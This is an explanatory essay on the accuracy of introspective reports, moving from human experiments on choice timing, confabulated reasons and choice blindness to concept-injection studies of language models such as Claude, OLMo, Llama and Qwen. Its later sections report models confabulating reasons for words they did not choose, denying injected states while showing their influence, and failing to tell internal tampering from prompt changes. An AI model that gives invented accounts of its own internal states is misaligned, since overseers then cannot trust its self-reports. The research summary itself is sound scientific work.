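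A computer picked the red circle at random, so people who had really chosen beforehand should have been right on about 20 per cent of the trials on which they claimed to have chosen. Bear reports in Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will* that the figure rose above 30 per cent when the circle turned red very quickly and fell to near 20 per cent at long delays. The excess was mostly confined to delays of about 250 milliseconds or less, whereas people who liked to claim success should have done so at every delay.

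Bear's explanation is that the brain registered the red circle while the person was still choosing, and that this drew her choice towards it. She then became aware of choosing and of the red circle in the wrong order. The illusion needn't happen often. If a share *f* of the claimed choices always went to the red circle, and the rest were random, then

share of correct choices = 0.2 × (1 − *f*) + *f* = 0.2 + 0.8*f*

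A rate of 30 per cent requires *f* to be 0.125, or one claimed choice in eight. In most trials, people may have chosen before the change, as they said they did.

A rate of 30 per cent could also arise without any influence on the choice. Suppose someone really chooses in time on 100 trials and is right on 20 of them. If she is a little unsure whether she was in time, she may dismiss 33 of the wrong trials as too late but keep all the right ones. She would then be correct on 20 of the remaining 67, or about 30 per cent. Such selective answers would be most common at short delays, where people are most often unsure.

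To try to limit doubts of this kind, Bear and Bloom ran a version with two circles of different colours. A new circle then appeared in the centre, and people indicated whether its colour matched their choice. The effect remained, although chance was now 50 per cent. Bear also reports a related experiment in which people did better than chance even when they were very confident of what they had chosen. That counts against plain guessing, but someone can be confident about which circle she chose and still be lenient in judging whether she chose it in time.

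### Attempts to explain the effect

Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono (2019), in *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task*, found a similar effect with delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, but not with a delay of 17 milliseconds. If the effect depended only on people not having finished choosing, it should have been large at the shortest delay. But 17 milliseconds is about one frame on an ordinary screen, so people may not have seen a separate change that could draw their attention.

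Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, tested the role of attention directly. In their first experiment, 25 students chose between two white circles, which then changed colour at the same time, one to red and the other to a different colour. With no single change to draw attention, the rate of "correct" choices no longer depended clearly on the delay. In the second experiment, with 25 other students, two small bars appeared briefly beside one of the circles as the colours changed.

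| Condition | Change in choosing red as the delay grows (coefficient) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | −0.02 | −0.09 to +0.04 |
| Bars beside the red circle | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Bars beside the other circle | +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.07 |

A negative coefficient means that people claimed the red circle more often at short delays. If the analysis used natural logarithms, a coefficient of −0.10 is a difference of about 7 percentage points between delays of 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. The interval for the experiment without bars nearly reaches −0.10, so that experiment alone is weak evidence that the effect had vanished. The comparison between the two bar positions is more convincing, because the same people did both and the difference was statistically reliable.

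These results also make selective answering a less likely explanation. In the experiment without bars, students dismissed 38 per cent of trials at the shortest delay as too late. If they had dismissed only wrong choices, about 80 per cent of their remaining choices would have been correct instead of half, and that share would have fallen steeply as the delay grew.

But attention doesn't explain everything. Bars beside the other circle should have drawn choices away from red at short delays, and they didn't. Shen and colleagues suggest that the question about red had already drawn attention to the red circle, cancelling the effect of the bars. But the same pull towards red had no clear effect in the first experiment, where nothing opposed it. They also didn't test the version in which the new circle appears in the centre, where a sudden change can't draw the eye straight to one of the options.

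Bear and Bloom acknowledged that people might instead have finished choosing but not fully stored the choice in memory when the circle turned red. Someone who had chosen the circle on the left would then remember choosing the red one on the right. Attention could alter that memory as easily as it could sway an unfinished choice, so Shen's results fit both explanations.

Later studies examined short and long delays separately. According to *Researchers find a fine timeline between delusion and reality* (2017), people who scored highly on a scale of delusion-like beliefs were more likely to claim correct predictions even when the delay was longer than 250 milliseconds. *Postdiction in Visual Awareness and Intrinsic Religiosity* (2022) again linked the effect at long delays to delusive thinking, but at short delays to religiosity. The researchers suggest that a quick change interferes with a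 prediction still in progress, while a late one comes after the prediction has been stored in memory. The different correlations at short and long delays are some reason to suspect two processes. But the delay measures only when the circle turned red, and a person could finish choosing and forget the choice within 200 milliseconds.

Which explanation is right matters for the timing of intentions. If the red circle influenced an unfinished choice, people thought they had finished choosing before it appeared when they in fact finished afterwards. A similar error in W would mean that awareness came later than Libet's students reported, which would widen the gap between the readiness potential and awareness. If the red circle instead changed people's memory of a finished choice, they were right that they had chosen in time and wrong only about which circle they chose.

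## Whether people know why they chose

Nobody has an independent record of when an intention became conscious, but researchers can sometimes find out why people made a choice. Suppose an experimenter picks half the participants at random and gives them extra information. If that half then chooses differently on average, the information caused the difference. The experimenter can ask those participants whether the information influenced them and score their answers against this result. This matters for the timing reports because people may infer why they chose something in much the same way as they may infer when they decided.

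### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop survey in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so they didn't differ in knit, weave or sheerness, which seem like good reasons to prefer one. But people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked why they had chosen a pair, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

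The result shows that some of these people were wrong, but not which ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 shoppers choose the right-most pair. If about 25 of them would have chosen it even without an effect of position, those 25 would be right to say that position made no difference to them. Position may also have made the right-most pair look sheerer. In that case, "it looked sheerer" is a true account of the last step in the choice, but it leaves out the effect of position. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

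They found similar errors with influences that are less embarrassing to admit. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

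To judge these answers, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = people who report an influence ÷ people the pair influenced

If 20 of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair and 10 of 100 say it without the pair, the pair influenced about 10. If five students report an influence, the ratio of reported to actual influence is 50 per cent. The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pair had influenced. Even a ratio of 100 per cent wouldn't show that the people who reported an influence were the ones the pair had influenced.

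People also said they were influenced by things that had no measurable effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from the errors how often people are wrong in everyday life. But Nisbett and Wilson also did badly at predicting which influences would matter.

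### Contents and processes

They argue that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental *processes* that lead from a stimulus to a judgement or choice. This claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, because they don't deny access to mental *contents*. On their account, a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she has, and knows more than an observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans.

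People easily confuse the thoughts that come to mind with the process that produces them. One man, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. The uncle's name was a thought he had on the way to the answer, but how his memory produced it remained unknown.

In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had earlier shown some of them a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. A psychology professor explained that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He may well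 have pictured them, but that doesn't explain how he solved the problem.

An intention is a content on this view. Nisbett and Wilson say that a person may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention when an observer does not. Their evidence therefore gives no direct reason to doubt that the woman watching Libet's clock knows she intended to move. But she could know that without having access to what caused the intention or how she arrived at a time for it.

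### Observers who guess

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by applying common theories about what usually causes what, rather than by observing the actual causes. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be relying on the common belief that people usually enjoy parties for that reason. An observer with the same theories should then give the same explanation.

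Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and rate the applicant. They independently varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then said how each of these five facts had affected their ratings. Observers, who never saw the file, said how such facts would affect their own ratings. The table compares the average answers.

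| Rating | Correlation of readers' and observers' reports | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials should count. Observers were equally accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of introspective awareness than correctness alone, requiring a report to be more accurate than an observer's guess.

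The test is a good one, but failing it doesn't prove that people lack access. Someone who looks inward and someone who guesses will agree whenever the common theory is true, so the ratings of intelligence could have come from either introspection or guessing. The agreement about liking is stronger evidence against access, because readers and observers made the same mistakes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises using this similarity as evidence, arguing that it confounds the test.

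The experiment also took the true effect of the spilled coffee to be the average difference between two groups of readers. If the spill made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly, but the averages would not show that they were right. Each correlation covers only five facts, so one or two unusual effects could change it a great deal. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes.

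### Reasons for choosing the other face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving a false explanation. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one to the participants, who picked it up and, on some trials, explained their choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. On three trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give them the face they had rejected.

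After excluding two people who had seen through the trick, the researchers had 354 switches to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting everything they said in interviews afterwards. They noticed switches no more often when the two faces were less alike, but somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed that they would have spotted such a switch.

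Some of the participants' explanations were confabulations that can't have been true. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a picture of a dark-haired one might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons, such as a nice face, could have applied to either woman.

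Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched and unswitched choices. This similarity doesn't establish that people's ordinary explanations are usually confabulated too, a radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention. Confabulated explanations could look exactly like accurate ones even if most ordinary explanations were accurate.

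The error may also begin with memory. A participant who has forgotten which face she chose, and has no reason to suspect a trick, will reasonably assume she chose the one in her hand. She may then accurately describe what she finds attractive about it, and be wrong only in thinking this was the reason for her earlier choice. In further experiments, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the switched picture as their own choice.

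People seem to rely partly on their own movements to tell whether they got what they chose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who reached the face they wanted through an incorrect action rejected it with very high confidence. People can therefore mistake an outcome they chose for one they did not choose, as well as the reverse.

### A guided interview

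In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) directly challenged the pessimistic conclusion by repeating the photograph experiment with one addition. Before participants saw the photograph again, an expert interviewer helped them describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues put the figure for the original procedure at about 20 per cent.

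They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. The rise in detection is very large, so choice blindness is not a fixed limit on what people can know. But detecting a switch requires knowing *which* face one chose, and the interview may have helped mainly with that. Someone who has just described a choice at length will remember the face better, even if everything she said about her reasons was wrong. She may also have become more alert. To separate these explanations, researchers could give another group an equally long interview about what the chosen face looked like, without asking how they chose it. If that group detected the switches just as often, that would suggest the original interview helped by improving memory of the face.

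In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) think optimists and pessimists about introspection may not contradict each other, because they expect different things from it. A single report may be a poor guide to someone's mental processes if we treat it as a complete and objective description of them.

### Comparing reported and actual weights

The photograph experiment can show that a reason is false, but it can't measure how well someone knows her real reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this for choices between options with several attributes, using people's choices to estimate how much each attribute mattered.

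Take a woman who is choosing a home to rent and cares only about its size and kitchen. Each attribute gets a score from 0 to 1, and she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. If she weighs them up fully, the value of a home to her is

value = 0.75 × size + 0.20 × kitchen

The following scores are invented:

| Home | Size | Kitchen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.715 |
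| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.470 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.515 |

She chooses A over B and D over C, and a researcher who doesn't know her weights can infer limits on them from these choices. A scores 0.4 higher than B on size and 0.8 lower on kitchen, so choosing A means she gives size more than twice the weight of the kitchen. C scores 0.1 higher than D on size and 0.6 lower on kitchen, so rejecting C means she gives size less than six times the weight of the kitchen. The true ratio is 3.75, and further choices would narrow the range. Her choices also help to reveal her method, since someone who looked only at size would have chosen C.

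Suppose she then reports weights of 0.70 and 0.30. She is off by 0.05 and 0.10, an average error of 0.075. A correlation would be useless here, because any two points lie on a straight line and give a correlation of 1 or −1 unless the weights are equal. Morris and colleagues used nine attributes and asked each person to make 100 choices. They fitted several models to the choices, because many people simplify by using a single attribute, treating all the relevant ones as equally important, or noting only which option is better on each. Only 40 per cent of people weighed everything up fully, although earlier research had assumed everyone did.

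Two studies used imaginary homes. A third used real films, and participants had to watch a trailer for one of the films they had chosen. Each study recruited 300 people.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices for each | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
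| Average error in a weight (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These are high correlations. When the researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction was 0.44, and none of them predicted more than 0.80. People were less accurate at describing their method, although they did much better than the one in six that Morris and colleagues expected from chance. Accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

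Morris and colleagues tested whether people could have inferred their weights from their choices, using a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. Other participants each saw all of one person's choices and received a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The choosers still did better than these observers. Their average correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Observers could therefore infer much of what the choosers knew, but not all of it.

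Their advantage need not come from introspection. A woman may already know that she hates small homes, and report a high weight for size without having noticed how she chose in the experiment. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for such private knowledge, which they classed as content. Morris and colleagues think it unlikely to explain everything, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers whose background was similar to the chooser's did no better than other observers. But people with similar backgrounds can have quite different tastes. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a more direct control, asking for the weights *before* people see the options. If those answers matched the choices as well as weights reported afterwards, people could have given accurate reports without observing themselves choose.

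The high correlations don't contradict the stocking result either. Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes listed in a table, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A shopper might know exactly how much she cares about sheerness and have no idea that she favours whatever is on the right. Morris and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of experiment by using subtle visual cues to change how people weigh the attributes, then testing whether people can report the change. An accurate report would be hard to explain as a guess. Other researchers have since tried a similar matching test on language models.

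### Errors about present experience

Nisbett and Wilson mostly did not challenge people's knowledge of their current sensations and feelings. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people often get these wrong too, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. He distinguishes such errors from not knowing why one chose a pair of socks, because he is concerned with the experience of looking at the socks.

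In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He considers this honestly, finds no anger and says so, but he thinks she is usually right. If she is, she judges his anger more accurately by reading his face than he does by looking inward. Someone could reply that the anger wasn't conscious, or that he felt it and gave it the wrong name. Schwitzgebel doubts that these replies explain every such mistake.

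Another of his examples is vision. Most people he asks say that a fairly wide area in front of them, perhaps a square foot of desk, looks clear all at once. But the eye picks out fine detail only within one or two degrees of where it is pointing, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. A reader can test this by drawing a playing card without looking at it, then slowly bringing it in from the side at arm's length while looking straight ahead. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen.

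Schwitzgebel admits that this measures what people can detect, and that the brain might use existing knowledge to fill in a clear experience. He still thinks people overestimate the clear area, because they move their eyes to whatever part they wonder about and find it clear each time. Moving their eyes changes what they see clearly, and interrupting people with a tone to ask about an intention may likewise change their experience of that intention.

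He also accepts that some judgements are about as safe as anyone could want, such as the judgement that one is seeing red while looking at a red object in good light. The dispute is about which other judgements are that safe. Nobody can settle it by checking whether people's answers are correct, because there is no independent measure of how clear the desk looks to them.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply that arguments for unreliability may depend on confusing two kinds of introspection, which are roughly being aware of an experience and judging that it has some feature. A person can be aware of an experience without making such a judgement, much as she can see a bird without seeing that it is a finch. Mistaken judgements therefore needn't mean that her awareness is faulty. This may defend the reliability of awareness, but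 it does little to support W, the reported time of an intention. Saying that an urge began when the spot was at a certain position is a judgement, and it can be wrong even if she was perfectly aware of the urge.

### When reports are more or less accurate

People explain their choices more accurately when asked how much they cared about an attribute they had in front of them than when asked to find an influence they had no reason to suspect. Direct questions don't solve the problem, because they can lead people to endorse any cause that sounds plausible, as many did with the power saw. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data to combine with other evidence. Someone could accept a person's report of what she was thinking and still doubt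 her account of what caused it.

Delay usually makes people's reports less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people within seconds or minutes, and expected that after longer delays their explanations would be more stereotyped, because they would have forgotten more of what had been present at the time. Tests have found that when people describe their thoughts after a task, they forget and invent a substantial amount. Morris and colleagues also asked afterwards, but their participants had applied much the same weights 100 times, so they could answer without remembering any single choice. Participants in Libet's experiment answered within seconds, but they had to remember one brief moment from one trial.

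Training can make people's reports of how they choose more accurate without improving their introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can partly report how they weigh evidence, but Nisbett and Wilson point out that they may just be repeating the rules they learned. Petitmengin's interviews are better evidence that guidance can draw attention to the choice itself, although the doubt about memory remains unresolved. In Morris's studies, people who rated themselves as more introspective were no more accurate.

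An accurate answer is also weaker evidence of introspection when an outsider could have guessed it. W is weak evidence by this standard, since people who watched a film of a stranger's hand gave a believable time for the stranger's decision. To show that people know more about their own intentions than a viewer could guess, researchers would need to compare both groups' answers with the truth. Morris and colleagues could do this because they estimated the weights from 100 choices, but a record of a button press doesn't provide an equivalent estimate of when awareness began.

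## Whether language models can report an altered internal state

Researchers can't plant an intention in a person at a known moment and then ask her when it became conscious. They have more control over a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. They can alter the model's internal state without changing the text it reads, then ask it whether anything is different. They know the right answer in advance, as experimenters do when they ask people to report when they felt a touch.

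A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the conversation into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not the reverse. The model uses the numbers at the last token to score every token that could come next. It picks one, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

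A language model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied the open model OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each cell of the grid, so 100 tokens of text produce about 33 million numbers. A single number rarely means much to a human reader, but a pattern across many of them can correspond to a topic such as bread.

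### Adding a concept to the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested nine Claude models with a method he calls concept injection. To find the activation pattern for bread, for example, he prompted a model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread", which removes what the requests have in common. He did this for 50 randomly chosen words.

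pattern for bread = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each cell held only three values. If the activations for bread are (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the average for other words is (0.5, 0.5, 1.2), the pattern is the difference, (1.5, 0, −0.2). Injecting it at strength 2 into a cell that holds (1, 1, 1) gives (4, 1, 0.6). The later layers compute from the altered numbers, although nothing in the conversation is about bread.

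Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey began adding the pattern just before the question and continued until the end of the answer. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say yes before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. A second language model judged the answers.

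Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released versions claimed to detect one. Choosing the layer and strength after seeing the results somewhat inflates the 20 per cent figure, but it is hard to see how that choice could produce correct answers if the model could not detect injections at all.

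Opus 4.1 failed in several ways. It usually denied any injection, sometimes while showing the injection's influence. In one such case, it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections made it talk about the concept without answering the question, or produce garbled text. In another case, it denied detecting anything, wrote the out-of-place word "amphitheaters", and then changed its answer. The changed answer doesn't count under the rule about saying yes first, because the model could have inferred the injection from what it had just written.

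The pattern may have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming an injected thought was the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials. It did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

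### Four criteria

Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

1. *Accuracy.* The description of the internal state has to be true.
2. *Grounding.* It has to depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because its training text said so is accurate but not grounded.
3. *Internality.* The influence can't run through the model's own earlier output, as it did with "amphitheaters".
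4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model has to represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely turn the state into words.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and strengthens whatever makes it produce the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as such answers usually do, and then say "love" because of the intervention. The answer is true and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have registered that state beforehand. Lindsey's yes-or-no question is meant to require an extra step, because the pattern for bread has no obvious tendency to make the model say yes. He says that this evidence is indirect and that he has not demonstrated the fourth condition.

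Other researchers use weaker or stronger definitions of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are interested in a stronger kind, in which one internal state represents something about another. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, and could be right every time without any such representation. None of these definitions addresses whether a model has experiences, and Lindsey doesn't claim that it does.

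### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's prefill experiment is the closest to the human experiments on intention. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but he prefilled the answer, which means he wrote a random word such as "bread" on the model's behalf. Then he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

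Next, he ran the same conversation with the pattern for "bread" added to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, which come before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often. He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and three further checks narrow down the explanation:

- Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't merely responding to a disturbance.
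- Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't overwritten the text.
- Injecting the pattern for "bread" *after* the prefilled word, at the question about whether the model had meant it, did not have a similar effect.

The most effective layer was a little over halfway through the model, and the layer that worked best in the first experiment had no effect here. These answers therefore seem to come from a different process than reports of injected thoughts do.

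When Opus 4.1 accepted a word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model then withdrew it. Lindsey counted such answers as accepting the word, so the measured effect includes some claims that the model later withdrew.

Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether it meant a word. It could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, or it could consult activations from before the word that already contained a prediction of what it would say. The injection shows that earlier activations matter, but they needn't contain anything like an intention. If the altered activations made the sentence seem connected with bread, "bread" would be a natural word to think of, and the model could infer that it had meant to say that word. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, since a model could preserve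 the words while processing their meaning differently.

### Comparison with changing a person's report

In both kinds of experiment, someone tampers with the evidence and a claim about an intention changes. The model's result is clearer in one respect, because the experimenter wrote the word and the model's claim that it meant to say it is therefore false, whereas nobody knows the true time of a person's intention.

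But the beeps, videos and magnetic pulses came after people had pressed a button, and they still shifted the reported time of the intention. Injecting a pattern after the prefilled word had no similar effect on the model. Lindsey calls the successful injection retroactive because it goes into an earlier part of the conversation, but he runs that conversation with the pattern already in place. The model has no record of an unaltered version that a later event could revise. The human equivalent would be to go back in time and plant an inclination before the movement, which no experimenter can do.

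The questions also differ, because people reported *when* they had intended a movement they made, while the model reported *whether* it had intended a word it hadn't produced. The experiments in which people defended a photograph they hadn't chosen are a closer match, although most people missed the switch and models usually report that they didn't intend the word. If an injected pattern works by making the word seem to fit, the model is inferring an intention from the word, roughly as those people may have inferred a choice from the photograph in their hand.

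### A push towards "yes"

A model that says "yes" to every question will appear to detect every injected thought. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of bias explained all the apparent detection in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score for "no" normally exceeded its score for "yes" by 3.96. The strongest injection at the earliest layer shifted this difference 3.19 points towards "yes", raising the odds of a "yes" from about 1 to 52 to about 1 to 2. Measured against the model's usual preference for "no", its detection accuracy was 97.3 per cent.

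But the same injection also moved the answers to unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, by 3.22 points. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the bias in the small model doesn't account for his result.

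A model might also be biased towards "yes" only on questions worded like the one about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had an injected thought as that it had one itself. Even at a layer where the two questions gave different results, Qwen said in 29 per cent of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have an injected thought more often than it made any of these other claims, so some effect remains, but much of the apparent detection at other layers may be agreement with an odd question.

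Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give another reason to think that bias doesn't fully explain the model's reports. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detected well, and injected the difference between each pair's patterns in both directions. If a pattern worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", its opposite should push it towards "no". In 23 per cent of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

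### Knowing that something changed

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect a change without detecting what it is. Across the layers they tested, Qwen's detection rate peaked at 54 per cent, but Qwen named the right concept on at most 14 per cent of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 definite wrong answers, 3,542 (75 per cent) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

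They also tested detection and naming separately. In one experiment, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, which made the answer easier to guess. This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and correct naming fell sharply. That makes sense if the model often names the concept correctly just because the injection is still pushing it to talk about that concept.

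Models name an injected concept much more easily when the experimenter has already written that they detected one. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested two models built differently from most chatbots, Mamba-3 and Nemotron. The evaluators began each answer with a statement that the model had detected an injected thought about a certain word, and the model filled in only the word. With the pattern for "lightning" injected, both models ranked "lightning" first. Without it, the word ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. Across all concepts, Mamba-3 got 49 of 101 right and Nemotron 93 of 99. A model can therefore be very good at turning an injected pattern into the corresponding word without having detected the injection.

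Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, and the false "apple" answers do look like confabulation. But on that account, people generally know the contents of their minds and not the processes behind them. A model that detects something unusual in its processing, but can't identify which concept is present, shows almost the opposite pattern.

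### Odd text and altered activations

Lindsey's trials had either an injection or nothing unusual. A model that reacted to anything odd would get the same score as one that could identify changes to its activations. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

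| Trial | Should an alarm for internal tampering go off? | Should an alarm for anything odd go off? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | No | No |
| Injected pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Text about an obsession | No | Yes |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result on ordinary and injected trials, but they also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. This may not be a mistake, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer for changes to the text. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the first test but also failed the second.

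These models evidently can't tell where the disturbance came from. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted models to report tampering, but it doesn't settle whether they introspect. Someone can notice an intrusive thought about bread without knowing whether an advertisement caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their origin. They conclude only that passing the simpler test isn't evidence of strong introspection.

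Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that Claude can distinguish the two sources to some extent. He injected an unrelated concept at the tokens of a sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models did both well above chance. However, each question specified which of the two to give, so the model never had to decide whether the concept came from the text. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

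They also examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text, without any later activations, did as well as the models or better. When the researchers trained the probe that produced the labels on shuffled data, so that the labels no longer related to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer. The classifier serves the same purpose as the observers who guessed other people's reasons. An overview of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their inner states as "mixed".

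### Finding the altered sentence

A bias towards answering "yes" wouldn't help a model identify where a change occurred. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a pattern into one of them, and asked which one had been changed. The model, which had failed the yes-or-no test, was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. It could also identify which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. It could do both only when the pattern was injected in the first few layers.

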